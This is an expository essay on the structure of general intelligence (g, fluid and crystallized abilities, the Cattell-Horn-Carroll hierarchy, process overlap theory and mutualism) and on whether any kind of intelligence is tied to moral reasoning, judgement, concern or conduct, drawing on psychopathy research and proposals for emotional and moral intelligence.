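# Whether General Intelligence Divides into Kinds, and Whether Any Kind Is Tied to Moral Reasoning

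## What the question asks

General intelligence is ability across many kinds of mental task, from arithmetic to following an argument. Psychologists have measured it for more than a century, but they and philosophers still disagree about whether it is one thing or several. A related dispute is whether a mind that reasons well in general will also reason well about right and wrong, and whether it will care about them.

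A hypothetical investment adviser has an IQ of 140, far above the average of 100, and defrauds her retired clients. She can accurately describe what the losses will do to them and predict which ones will be too ashamed to complain. She agrees that fraud is wrong, but none of this bothers her, and she carries on. Most people would call her intelligent, and many would also say something is missing from her mind. Whether the missing thing is a kind of intelligence depends partly on what "general intelligence" means, and researchers use the phrase in two ways.

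### Two meanings of general intelligence

In the psychology of testing, "general intelligence" usually refers to g, the single factor that summarises the positive correlations among scores on different mental tests. People who do well on vocabulary tend to do well on spatial puzzles and number problems too. The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and proposed g to account for it.

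Understood this way, g describes differences between people. Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, compare it to birth weight. Differences in birth weight may help to explain later differences in health and athletic ability, yet no baby contains a birth-weight mechanism that causes them. Everyone has a level of g in the same way that everyone has a birth weight. They quote Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, who wrote that nobody could have discovered it by studying a single person. Other researchers look for a cause inside the head. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates "psychometric g", the well-established statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a capacity that would explain it. Spearman thought of that capacity as a mental energy, but its existence is not well established.

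Philosophers and AI researchers usually use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn and act across very different subjects, which a mind could have even if there were no other minds to compare it with. LessWrong's *General intelligence*, a reference entry on a forum about reasoning and AI, illustrates this ability by comparing humans with other species. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb inside it. On this view g is the wrong thing to study because it describes differences between people. A "Fly-Q" that ranked pigeons by speed and turning radius would similarly fail to explain how birds stay in the air.

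The breadth is a matter of degree. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the label even for people, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. The LessWrong entry agrees in part, noting that people learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus. It claims only that human ability applies far more widely than a chimpanzee's.

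*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines the two meanings. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts a classification of abilities, which psychologists derived largely from differences between people, into a test for a single machine. The test has ten equally weighted parts, among them mathematics, working memory and visual processing. None of the ten is moral, so the adviser's fraud would not lower her score.

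There is evidence that the two meanings give different results in practice. Schmiedek et al. (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, gave 101 young adults nine tests of memory and mental speed on about 100 days each. The usual g appeared when they compared people with one another, but it was much weaker when they compared one person's good and bad days. On an index where 3 would mean that all nine tests share equally in a common factor, differences between people scored 2.93, and daily ups and downs, with gains from practice removed, scored 1.06.

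If people who score high on intelligence tests also reasoned better about moral problems, that would be a fact about how people differ. It would leave open whether any one mind uses the same mechanisms for both. Whether a mind could be generally capable and still lack moral concern is a separate question that needs different evidence. One well-documented case would show that it could, however rare such people are.

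### Four things "moral" can refer to

Moral reasoning is working out what is right or wrong and why. Moral judgement is the verdict, whether or not any reasoning led to it. Moral concern is caring about what is right, or about the welfare of others, enough to affect what one does. Moral conduct is doing the right thing.

Moral reasoning, judgement, concern and conduct can each occur without the next. A medical student can set out the case for and against assisted dying without reaching a verdict, which is reasoning without judgement. An adviser who knows it is wrong to defraud her clients but doesn't care about them has judgement without concern. A clerk in her office might discover the fraud, worry about the clients and draft a letter to the regulator, but fail to act on his concern because he fears for his job.

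Researchers have looked for the adviser's combination in psychopathy, a personality pattern of callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and antisocial conduct. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) reported finding it, and titled their paper *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They gave 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 people without convictions 21 dilemmas about harming someone for a greater benefit, and the three groups gave similar answers. The offenders with psychopathy cannot serve as examples of the adviser, because the researchers had IQ scores for only seven of the 14, and those scores averaged about 82.

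Their wording also calls for care, because "Would you" do it is a question about conduct, and a person can expect to do what they judge wrong. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites studies that link psychopathy to choices of action without a matching difference in moral judgements. Experimenters may therefore get different answers depending on whether they ask what people would do or what they judge to be wrong.

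People don't always go through the four in order, either. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* illustrates this with the parable of the good Samaritan. The priest and the Levite, whose work has given them long practice in moral judgement, hurry past the injured man. The Samaritan is moved and helps him, apparently without much deliberation.

The American psychologist James Rest divided morality a little differently in the 1980s, into sensitivity (noticing the moral side of a situation at all), judgement, motivation and carrying the action through. Narvaez (2017) treats these as skills that teachers can train. If they are separate, a person's score on one should be a poor guide to their score on another. *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) tested this on the records of 385 dental students from five year-groups and found correlations between −.08 and .34.

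### When two abilities count as distinct

A correlation coefficient, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to +1. At +1, a person's standing on one test exactly determines their standing on the other. At 0, a straight-line prediction of one score from the other is no better than guessing the average. A negative value means that high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other.

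The coefficient also gives the best guess. Measure every score by its distance from the average, in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average). If r is .70, someone who stands one standard deviation above average on the first test will stand, on the best straight-line guess, .70 of one above average on the second. The guesses are therefore only .70 times as spread out as the real scores. Statisticians usually express variation as variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so the guesses have .70 × .70 = .49 of the variance of the real scores. This is what it means to say that one test "accounts for" 49 per cent of the variance in the other:

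share of variance = r²

The share of variation that one measure predicts in another is the square of their correlation. The LessWrong entry doesn't square the correlation of .67 between pupils' French and English marks, so it gives the share as 67 per cent when the correct figure is about 45 per cent. For the dental students, even the highest correlation, .34, means that one measure predicts less than 12 per cent of the variation in the other.

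A weak correlation is the most common evidence that two abilities are distinct, but it can mislead. Careless scoring weakens correlations, and the raters of the dental students' sensitivity test agreed so poorly that the researchers had 120 portfolios scored again. Correlations also depend on who is tested. They are weaker among similar people, whose scores vary little, and students who have all got into dental school are probably more alike than most people. Very mixed groups produce stronger correlations. Krakauer treated 19 language models as test-takers on five benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, against 40 to 60 per cent in typical human data. Part of the reason is that early models were bad at everything and later ones were good at everything.

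Different causes are better evidence of different kinds, where researchers can find them. Autistic traits and psychopathic tendencies can both make a child seem uncaring, and both are highly heritable. But *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) cites earlier research which found that the genetic influences on them are largely separate.

Psychologists also look for a dissociation, a case in which one ability is impaired while another is intact. A single case is weak evidence that the abilities are separate. If a patient fails task A but manages task B, A may simply be harder, so mild general damage affects only A. A second patient who manages A but fails B rules out that explanation, and the two cases together are called a double dissociation.

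Jones and colleagues studied 96 boys aged 9 to 16, of whom 21 had psychopathic tendencies and 21 had autism. The boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than comparison boys about making a victim feel bad if they used aggression to get something. They had no trouble working out what characters in a story believed. The autistic boys did worse at working out other people's thoughts but reported ordinary concern for victims.

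The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it seems. On the story task, every group scored near the maximum of 14, and even the autistic boys averaged 13.2. On the other task, which asked boys to describe what animated triangles were doing, those with psychopathic tendencies scored between the comparison boys and the autistic boys and did not differ reliably from either. Later work is mixed. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, that linked psychopathy to both a weaker understanding and a weaker sharing of other people's feelings. The deficit in sharing was slightly larger. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* cites a review that found no consistent empathy deficit in psychopathy.

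To show in this way that general intelligence and moral concern are distinct, a researcher would need to find real people like the adviser, and also people who do badly on tests of reasoning but are troubled when they see someone hurt.

Philosophers sometimes use a stricter standard, reserving the term "natural kind" for a category that reflects a real division in the world. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts such kinds with arbitrary groupings. In *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, Serpico (2018) argues that general intelligence is not a natural kind. In his account, g summarises correlations among test scores and explains about 40 per cent of their variance, and psychologists disagree about whether any single ability lies behind it. If he is right, a "kind of intelligence" is at best a useful grouping of abilities, though correlations, causes and dissociations can still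 show which groupings are useful.

### Ways of being tied to morality

A kind of intelligence might be tied to morality by definition, because people won't call someone "intelligent" who lacks some moral quality. Some communities come close to this. In *Street Smarts*, a philosophical study of everyday talk about intelligence, Curry (2021) reports that the Chewa of Zambia treat obedience and cooperation as central to intelligence, and that the Luo of Kenya have a separate term for intelligence based on respect. A Chewa speaker might well deny that the adviser is intelligent. A Western psychologist who disagreed could still accept everything the speaker said about what the adviser can do and what she cares about, and differ only over how to use the word "intelligent".

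Intelligence and moral reasoning might instead be tied because they share mental processes. Working out whom a plan will hurt takes memory, planning and a grasp of what other people think, all of which Hendrycks and colleagues count as parts of general intelligence. Someone who lost these abilities would presumably get worse at moral reasoning too. But a person can have them without caring about others. The adviser uses her grasp of other minds to choose her victims, and Jones and colleagues warn that training people with psychopathic tendencies to recognise emotions may only make them better manipulators.

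A statistical association is a looser tie, requiring only that people who score higher on one measure tend to score higher on the other, for whatever reason. Longer schooling, for instance, could raise both vocabulary and scores on a test of moral reasoning even if the two had no mental process in common. Such associations can change from place to place. Curry describes a study in Usenge, Kenya, by the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko, in which children who knew more about herbal medicine tended to do worse on a test of English vocabulary. Many families there placed little value on formal schooling and a good deal on healing skills. A correlation between intelligence and moral reasoning in one country's students might likewise reflect what their schools teach.

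The most demanding tie is motivational, in that understanding that an act is wrong would itself move a person not to do it. Moral internalists hold that sincerely judging an act wrong necessarily brings some motivation not to do it, so they have to say that the adviser as described is impossible. Either she feels some pull against the fraud, or she does not sincerely judge it wrong and is repeating what other people say. Philosophers who reject internalism can accept the description as given.

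## Fluid, crystallized and other broad abilities

The adviser's IQ of 140 summarizes how she scored on a set of short tests compared with other people her age. Whether it summarizes one ability or several depends on how scores on such tests correlate. Psychologists investigate this with factor analysis, which accounts for the correlations among many tests with a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors.

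### From a table of correlations to g

Suppose several hundred people take two tests of reasoning with unfamiliar patterns and two tests of knowledge, and their scores correlate like this:

| | Reasoning 1 | Reasoning 2 | Knowledge 1 | Knowledge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning 1 | 1 | .6 | .4 | .4 |
| Reasoning 2 | .6 | 1 | .4 | .4 |
| Knowledge 1 | .4 | .4 | 1 | .6 |
| Knowledge 2 | .4 | .4 | .6 | 1 |

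In practically every set of mental tests, all the correlations between tests are positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. According to Jensen's summary in *General Intelligence Factor* (1984), Spearman proposed that this happens because each test measures both g, which all tests have in common, and an ability specific to that test.

A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. If g is the only thing two tests share, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings on g. Tests with loadings of .8 and .5, for example, would correlate at .8 × .5 = .40.

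The correlations in the table above cannot come from g alone. If the tests shared nothing but g, the correlation between any two of them would be the product of their g loadings. Multiplying the correlation between the two reasoning tests by the correlation between the two knowledge tests would then give the product of all four loadings. Pairing each reasoning test with a different knowledge test and multiplying those two correlations would give the same product. In the table, however, the first result is .6 × .6 = .36 and the second is .4 × .4 = .16.

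At least one pair must therefore share something besides g. The usual next step is to give each pair a factor of its own, called a group factor. If the two tests in a pair load equally on their group factor, each loading is the square root of .6, or about .77. A reasoning test and a knowledge test then correlate only because the two group factors do:

.77 × (correlation between the factors) × .77 = .40

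The factors must therefore correlate at .40 ÷ .60 = .67.

Placing g above both factors can also explain that correlation. If the factors load equally on g, each loading is the square root of .67, or about .82. Each test's loading on g is then .77 × .82 = .63, so g accounts for .63², or 40 per cent, of the variance in each test. The group factor accounts for a further 20 per cent, and the remaining 40 per cent is specific to the test or is measurement error.

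A psychologist could describe these results as one general ability with two branches, or as two abilities, reasoning and knowledge, that tend to go together. Both descriptions reproduce all six correlations exactly, so giving the same four tests to more people would not show which is right.

The figure of .82 also depends on the assumption that the two loadings are equal. Any two loadings whose product is .67 would fit just as well, including 1.00 for reasoning and .67 for knowledge, in which case the reasoning factor would be g. Researchers need at least three group factors to determine the loadings from the data. Even with more than three, they disagree about whether reasoning and g are the same.

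### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy

In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone played down g and described several "primary mental abilities", such as verbal comprehension, skill with numbers and spatial visualisation. Raymond Cattell, a former student of Spearman's, split g into fluid and crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems that depend little on learned knowledge. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and skill built up by learning. According to Cattell's "investment theory", people build crystallized intelligence by applying their fluid ability to whatever their surroundings give them to learn.

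Cattell's collaborator John Horn added further abilities, bringing the total to nine or ten by the mid-1990s. The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed several hundred earlier sets of test data and in 1993 published a three-level hierarchy of abilities. *Giftedness*, a review of theories of high ability, describes this hierarchy as having more than 70 narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad abilities in the middle and g at the top. The four-test example is a small version of the same structure.

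The combined Cattell-Horn-Carroll model now guides the design of most major intelligence tests, but the three men disagreed about general intelligence (g). McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts that the test author Richard Woodcock negotiated the label in 1999 for the convenience of people developing new tests. Horn thought g was a statistical abstraction. Carroll believed it might reflect something biological, though he conceded that it could be a "mathematical artifact". Cattell took a position between them, proposing several general capacities instead of one.

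When interpreting factor analyses, Carroll took uncorrelated scores on two tests as a sign that the underlying processes differed, but he was much more reluctant to conclude from correlated scores that the processes were the same.

### What the tests involve, and what ageing does to the scores

Matrix tests are the best-known measure of fluid intelligence. The test-taker sees a grid of shapes with one piece missing, works out the rules by which the shapes change, and picks the missing piece from several options. Vocabulary tests, in which people define words, measure crystallized intelligence. Digit span measures working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The examiner reads out a string of digits, and the test-taker repeats it in the same order, then backwards, then from lowest to highest. Timed tasks such as copying symbols measure processing speed, and tasks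 such as arranging blocks to match a pattern measure visual processing.

Scores on fluid tests usually peak in early adulthood and then decline. Vocabulary and general knowledge typically keep growing through middle age and hold up well into later life. A woman of 70 may define more words than she could at 25 but solve fewer matrix problems. Her IQ can still stay at 100, because examiners compare her with people her own age.

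Some of the apparent decline in fluid ability is a difference between generations. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More Than “Just 1 g”?*, note that certain fluid tests are especially sensitive to the Flynn effect, the rise in average test scores over the twentieth century. Older people tested today may therefore do worse than younger ones partly because they were born earlier. They suggest that the rest of the decline occurs because fluid reasoning depends on more localised brain structures, which age can damage more easily, while knowledge depends on a widely distributed network with plenty of spare capacity. If ageing affects the two abilities differently, at least some of their causes must differ, which supports a real division between them.

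### Why all mental tests correlate

The simplest explanation is that a single property of the brain or mind affects performance on every test. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares this to a set of mediocre thermometers. Their readings rise and fall together because temperature affects them all, and a factor analysis of the readings would recover the temperature. If g is like this, it is a real capacity, and differences in g cause differences in test scores. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) lists candidates for this property, including processing speed, working memory, control of attention and the functioning of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. After a century of research, psychologists have not agreed on any of them.

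In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that tests could correlate without any common cause. In his theory the mind has very many small processes, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

The four-test table illustrates how this could work. Suppose each test draws on 100 processes, people's levels on different processes are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and a test score is the sum of the levels on its processes. The correlation between two tests is then the proportion of processes they share. If the two reasoning tests share 60 processes, the two knowledge tests share 60, and each reasoning test shares 40 with each knowledge test, the correlations are 0.6 within each pair and 0.4 between the pairs, as in the table.

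This can happen even if no process enters all four tests. Suppose each possible group of three tests shares its own set of 20 processes, the two reasoning tests share another 20, the two knowledge tests share another 20, and each test has 20 that no other test uses. Factor analysis would still yield a g that accounted for 40 per cent of the variance, though nothing in the mind would correspond to it.

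Arthur Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, which is odd if high loadings come from drawing on many processes. They also argued that brain damage sometimes impairs only one ability, whereas on Thomson's theory it should cause general impairment. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how robust the findings behind these objections are. A more basic weakness is that Thomson never specified what the bonds were.

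Process overlap theory, by Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, partly fills that gap. Its main candidates are executive processes, which direct attention, keep a goal in mind and suppress distractions. Many different tests draw on these processes, while fewer draw on verbal or spatial ones. No single process is necessary for every test item.

Kovacs and Conway also propose that strength in one domain cannot make up for weakness in another. A person has to meet a spatial item's executive and spatial demands separately, so the chances multiply. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of meeting the executive demands and a 90 per cent chance of meeting the spatial demands has a 45 per cent chance of solving the item. Perfect spatial ability would raise that only to 50 per cent. Weak executive processes therefore hold down scores on many tests at once, which makes the tests correlate. Kovacs and Conway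 (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities and does not reflect an underlying general one. Conway and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not yet specify which executive processes are involved or how they are related.

Abilities might also come to correlate because they help one another to develop. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out more unfamiliar words from context. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) introduced this idea under the name of mutualism. The model adapts equations from ecology, where populations can help each other to grow:

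dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's current level of ability i, and aᵢ is how fast it grows. Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own, which depends on genes and environment, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The first term describes growth that slows as the ability nears its limit, and the second adds the help from other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

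Each ability thus ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. If two abilities have uncorrelated limits with equal variance, and each gains a fifth of the other's level, their final levels will correlate at (2 × .2) ÷ (1 + .2²), or about .38, even though they have no common cause.

If sampling, process overlap or mutualism is the whole explanation, g is only a summary. Van der Maas and colleagues compare such a factor to an economic index, which describes how companies are doing but does not cause their success.

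A simple version of the mutualism model and a model with one common cause imply exactly the same correlations among scores from a single occasion, so researchers have looked at how scores change over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more on matrix reasoning, and those who started out better at matrix reasoning gained more vocabulary. Investment theory predicts that reasoning will help vocabulary to grow, but not the reverse. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same two-way pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Neither study raised anyone's vocabulary to see whether reasoning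 improved, so some other influence, such as good schooling, could explain both gains.

There is also evidence against mutualism. If abilities become correlated because they help each other, g should presumably strengthen during childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) examined data on 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90 and found that g strengthened only weakly, up to about age 10. Most or all of that increase seemed to come from differences in the number of tests given at each age. Defenders of mutualism have replied that the argument's main premise is wrong.

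More than one explanation may be right. Van der Maas and colleagues suggest that working memory could be a real capacity that helps many other abilities, in which case it might correlate almost perfectly with g even if g were only a summary. If g is a single capacity, any correlation between g and moral reasoning might mean that people use that capacity to think about right and wrong. But if g is a summary, the correlation might mean only that moral reasoning tests require some of the same processes as other tests, perhaps vocabulary or control of attention.

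### "Proto g" and "neo g"

Sarraf and colleagues propose two general factors, one a real cause and the other a summary. They start from a puzzle in data analysed by Caemmerer (2020), which cover 66 tests from six batteries and 3,927 people aged 6 to 18. Among the broad abilities, fluid intelligence loads .99 on g, making the two almost indistinguishable, while crystallized intelligence loads .81. Yet individual knowledge tests load slightly more highly on g than individual fluid tests do, averaging .71 against .66.

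Their solution is that fluid intelligence consists of several control processes, including working memory and abstract reasoning, which no single test can fully capture. Together these processes act as a common cause of test performance, which they call "neo g". A vocabulary test, by contrast, is a good indicator of how well the brain as a whole acquires and stores information. Many separate influences on that capacity, rather than a single cause, add up to "proto g". The names come from their speculation that proto g evolved with very simple nervous systems and neo g with more complex ones.

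A second g may not be needed to explain why the knowledge tests load more highly on g than the fluid tests do. A test's loading on g is its loading on its broad ability multiplied by that ability's loading on g. This is .88 × .81 = .71 for the knowledge tests and .67 × .99 = .66 for the fluid tests. The knowledge tests have the higher loading because they correlate more strongly with one another, which can happen in an ordinary hierarchy with one g. Sarraf and colleagues calculated these loadings from such a hierarchy, though they call the pattern anomalous for it.

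They also treated the tests as a network, linking those that correlated strongly enough. The 12 purest knowledge tests had 97 per cent of the possible links, and the 12 purest fluid tests had about 55 per cent. This, too, would be expected if knowledge tests resemble one another more than fluid tests do.

Their genetic evidence is more independent, but it is weak. They reanalysed four studies to see whether genetic influences that bypass the ordinary g affect knowledge tests more than fluid ones. The average difference was .04, with a standard error of .019, and ranged from −.004 in one study to .122 in another. In one study, 14 of 20 tests showed a positive direct genetic effect, which they take as a sign of a second general factor. They put the probability of this happening by chance at .037, but that is the probability of exactly 14 heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin. The relevant probability,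 of 14 or more, is about .058.

Fluid intelligence and g are not so nearly identical in other data. When McGrew analysed 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19, crystallized intelligence had a loading of .89 on g and fluid intelligence .83. How closely fluid intelligence matches g seems to depend on which tests researchers use.

### Looking for moral content

None of the broad abilities in these models is about right and wrong. Carroll's eight were fluid intelligence, crystallized intelligence, memory and learning, visual perception, auditory perception, retrieval from memory and two kinds of speed. A later version has 16, with additions such as reading and writing. McGrew mentions a proposal to add emotional intelligence, but a person can have that without caring about other people.

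The lack of a moral factor does not show that there is no moral ability, because factor analysis can only group the tests that researchers put into it. A battery without music tests, for example, would never produce a musical factor. Test designers built the standard batteries to measure things other than moral ability.

Among tests of broad abilities, the Comprehension test in the Wechsler scales, a widely used family of intelligence tests, comes closest to morality. *Animacy Processing in Autism* describes an adult version with 18 questions about social situations and practices, such as what the person would do on finding a wallet in the street. Examiners score each answer 0, 1 or 2 for appropriateness. According to the same paper, the test measures practical judgement, knowledge of social life and the development of a person's "moral conscience".

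The adviser knows that the appropriate answer to the wallet question is to hand the wallet in, and she would get her two points even if she would really keep it. The question tests whether someone knows a social rule and can state it, which depends on crystallized knowledge. *Meta-Analysis of Cognitive Performance in Neurodevelopmental Disorders during Adulthood* accordingly groups Comprehension with Vocabulary and other verbal tests, as a measure of verbal reasoning and social inference.

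Comprehension does not normally count towards an adult's full-scale IQ either. *WAIS–IV vs. WAIS-5* (2026), a comparison by the tests' publisher, Pearson, lists it as a supplemental test in the 2008 edition and a secondary one in the 2024 edition.

A high score also seems to be a poor guide to how a person treats others. *The WISC-III comprehension and picture arrangement subtests as measures of social functioning* (Arvanitakis, 2001) compared the scores of 74 children aged 8 to 12 with reports on their social lives from the children themselves and their teachers, and with nominations by their classmates. With general intelligence held constant, Comprehension scores were related only to how socially capable the children believed they were. The study was small and measured social skills, not honesty or kindness, but it gives no reason to treat the score as a measure of conscience.

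## Practical, emotional and moral intelligence

Factor analysis cannot find an ability that nobody has tested. Some psychologists have therefore first asked what people do well, then how to measure it. Their lists of abilities go far beyond what IQ tests measure, and some include moral intelligence.

### Gardner's eight intelligences

In *Who Owns Intelligence?*, the American psychologist Howard Gardner explains that he began by asking how the human mind evolved and which skills different communities have valued. He concluded that everyone has at least eight intelligences, in different proportions. Success in school and on IQ tests depends mostly on two of them, linguistic and logical-mathematical. The rest are musical, spatial, bodily-kinesthetic (skilled use of the body), naturalist (telling plants, animals and other natural things apart), interpersonal (understanding other people) and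 intrapersonal (understanding oneself).

In his 1983 book *Frames of Mind*, Gardner set out eight criteria for judging each candidate intelligence. An intelligence should have its own basic operations, such as sensitivity to pitch in music, and brain damage should be able to impair or spare it independently of other abilities. It should have prodigies or savants, a recognisable path from beginner to expert, and a plausible evolutionary history. Gardner also looks for support from laboratory experiments and test scores, and for a system of symbols such as musical notation.

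The evidence from test scores is mixed. Gardner and his colleagues designed Project Spectrum, a set of activities closer to young children's daily routine than ordinary tests are. Castejon, Perez and Gilar (2010), in *Confirmatory factor analysis of Project Spectrum activities*, analysed the scores of 393 children in kindergarten and first grade. They compared a model of six unrelated abilities with models in which the six correlate or fall under one or two general factors. The abilities were less separate from g than Gardner's supporters claim, but less unified than defenders of g claim. *Inteligências múltiplas de Gardner* also reports a general factor in six of the activities, among 294 children aged 5 to 7.

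Gardner's supporters can explain a general factor in ordinary tests by noting that most of these tests depend on language and logic. That explanation is weaker for activities his own group designed. But the 294 children did tasks in areas such as mathematics, music and movement, and none in interpersonal intelligence, the kind closest to morality.

### Sternberg's three abilities

Robert Sternberg divides intelligence into analytic, creative and practical abilities, according to what each is used for. In *Personal Wisdom in the Balance*, he writes that the conventional notion of intelligence covers memory and analysis but leaves out creative and practical skills. A fraudulent financial adviser needs analytic ability to check that her figures will survive an audit, creative ability to invent an investment that does not exist, and practical ability to get a nervous widower to sign.

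*Confirmatory factor analysis of the Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test (Level H)* compared several models of Spanish test-takers' scores, including a single intelligence, a traditional set of factors and Sternberg's three abilities. Sternberg's model fitted best. But abilities can be distinguishable without being independent of g. In the four-test example, reasoning and knowledge needed separate factors, yet g still accounted for 40 per cent of the variance in each test.

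Stronger evidence would be a practical ability that hardly correlates with IQ. Sternberg's study of herbal knowledge in Usenge provides some evidence of this kind, but both of its tests measured knowledge, so the result may reflect what each child had the chance to learn.

### Emotional intelligence as an ability

Some writers use "emotional intelligence" for a mixture of traits such as optimism and motivation, often measured by questionnaire. Emotion Researcher's *Emotional Intelligence* points out that it is easy to agree with a statement like "I am sensitive to the feelings and emotions of others". Other psychologists use the term for an ability to reason about emotions, which they test by giving people problems to solve.

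The best-known test of this kind is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, or MSCEIT. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025) describes its latest edition, which measures how well people perceive emotions, connect them with things such as bodily sensations, understand them and manage them.

Questions about emotions have no established correct answers, so the test's designers first proposed counting the most common answer as correct. Critics replied that this might overlook people with an unusually good understanding of emotions. The designers then polled experts and scored each answer by the share who chose it, so an answer chosen by 81 per cent earned .81 of a point. For the new edition, eight psychologists worked from manuals summarising research on emotion, argued over their disagreements and threw out questions without a clear answer.

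According to the same paper, emotional intelligence correlates at around .60 with other broad abilities, after correction for measurement error. If g were the only link between them, and each ability loaded on it equally, the loadings would be about .77. That would make emotional intelligence a typical broad ability in the hierarchy. MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*, proposed adding it at the same level as fluid intelligence and visual processing. Their evidence came from a single test, the MSCEIT, so the result might have been specific to it. Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019), in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, used different tests with 830 people and reached a similar conclusion.

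The parts of emotional intelligence are harder to separate. *How multidimensional is emotional intelligence* (2021) examined another test and found that only emotion regulation had enough reliable variance beyond a general ability factor to justify a separate score.

Gardner has a different objection. He thinks people confuse understanding emotions with using that understanding kindly, and that the journalist Daniel Goleman sometimes does this in his 1995 bestseller *Emotional Intelligence*, by reserving the term for people who comfort others, settle conflicts or cooperate. An ability test can include a question about which remark would calm a frightened person, but a correct answer doesn't show that someone would use the remark kindly. The adviser would answer correctly, having used it to calm a client who was about to call a lawyer.

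### Proposals for a moral intelligence

In a passage quoted in *Beyond Ethics*, the business leadership writers Doug Lennick and Fred Kiel define moral intelligence as a mental capacity to determine how universal human principles should apply to one's own life. They divide it into ten competencies under the headings of integrity, responsibility, compassion and forgiveness. The ten include telling the truth, keeping promises, admitting mistakes and actively caring about others. Most of them are ways a good person behaves, although the definition describes an ability to reason.

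Carmen Tanner and Markus Christen proposed a more analytical list in 2014. Fair and Fasko (2025), in their research review *Intelligence and Moral Development*, list its five competences as moral compass, commitment, sensitivity, problem solving and resoluteness. Roughly, a person needs moral standards, the desire to live up to them, the ability to notice when they matter, the skill to find a solution and the persistence to carry it out. All but the moral compass resemble Rest's four components.

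Sternberg added a "trilogy theory" in 2025, which Fair and Fasko summarise. In it, moral intelligence consists of the knowledge, skills and inclinations people need to apply universal moral principles to their own problems and to those of groups and whole societies. The theory has three parts: the mental processes involved, the content they work on (the principles), and the forces in a person's character and situation that affect whether moral intelligence leads to action.

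Gardner doubts that "moral intelligence" is a useful term, and thinks people who use it are expressing a wish that cleverness and goodness went together. He prefers to treat every intelligence as morally neutral. He points out that Goethe used a gift for language to write great verse and Goebbels used one to spread hatred. He accepts that there may be an intelligence for recognising when a situation raises moral considerations, but says Hitler and Stalin may have been good at this and either not cared or followed a morality of their own.

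### Does a moral test have right answers?

Gardner also worries about scoring because, he argues, people disagree about what it means to be good beyond a few platitudes. Even the intelligence-test question about finding money in the street has this problem. A test-taker might have good reason not to hand the money in, such as a hungry child or a local police force that is hostile to people like her.

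A test of honesty can measure behaviour or moral judgement. Researchers can often check whether someone lied, and in the late 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested more than 10,000 schoolchildren for their tendency to lie, cheat and steal. Whether someone should have told the truth is a moral question, and the answer depends on the case. In a study of 7- and 8-year-olds cited by Fair and Fasko, all the children thought it wrong to deceive a teacher who had told a pupil not to harm others, but 82 per cent approved of deceiving a teacher who had ordered one pupil to harm another. A test that always scored the honest answer as correct would mark most of these children wrong.

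Noticing harm looks easier to score. A test-taker who watches a video of four children shutting a fifth out of their game until she cries, and sees nothing wrong, has missed something. But people also disagree about what counts as harm. The psychologist Kurt Gray, whom Fair and Fasko discuss, argues that moral disputes come down to competing perceptions of harm. If he is right, judges will disagree about who is being hurt in the cases where people most want moral guidance.

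A panel could deal with this as the MSCEIT's experts did, by discarding every question on which its members disagree. But only the easy questions would remain, and someone could answer them all correctly without knowing what to do when two duties conflict. Agreement is also weaker evidence of correctness for moral questions than for questions about emotions. The emotion panel could consult research on what people feel and why, whereas no experiment can show that a moral verdict is correct. Panel members from one culture might also agree only because they share its prejudices.

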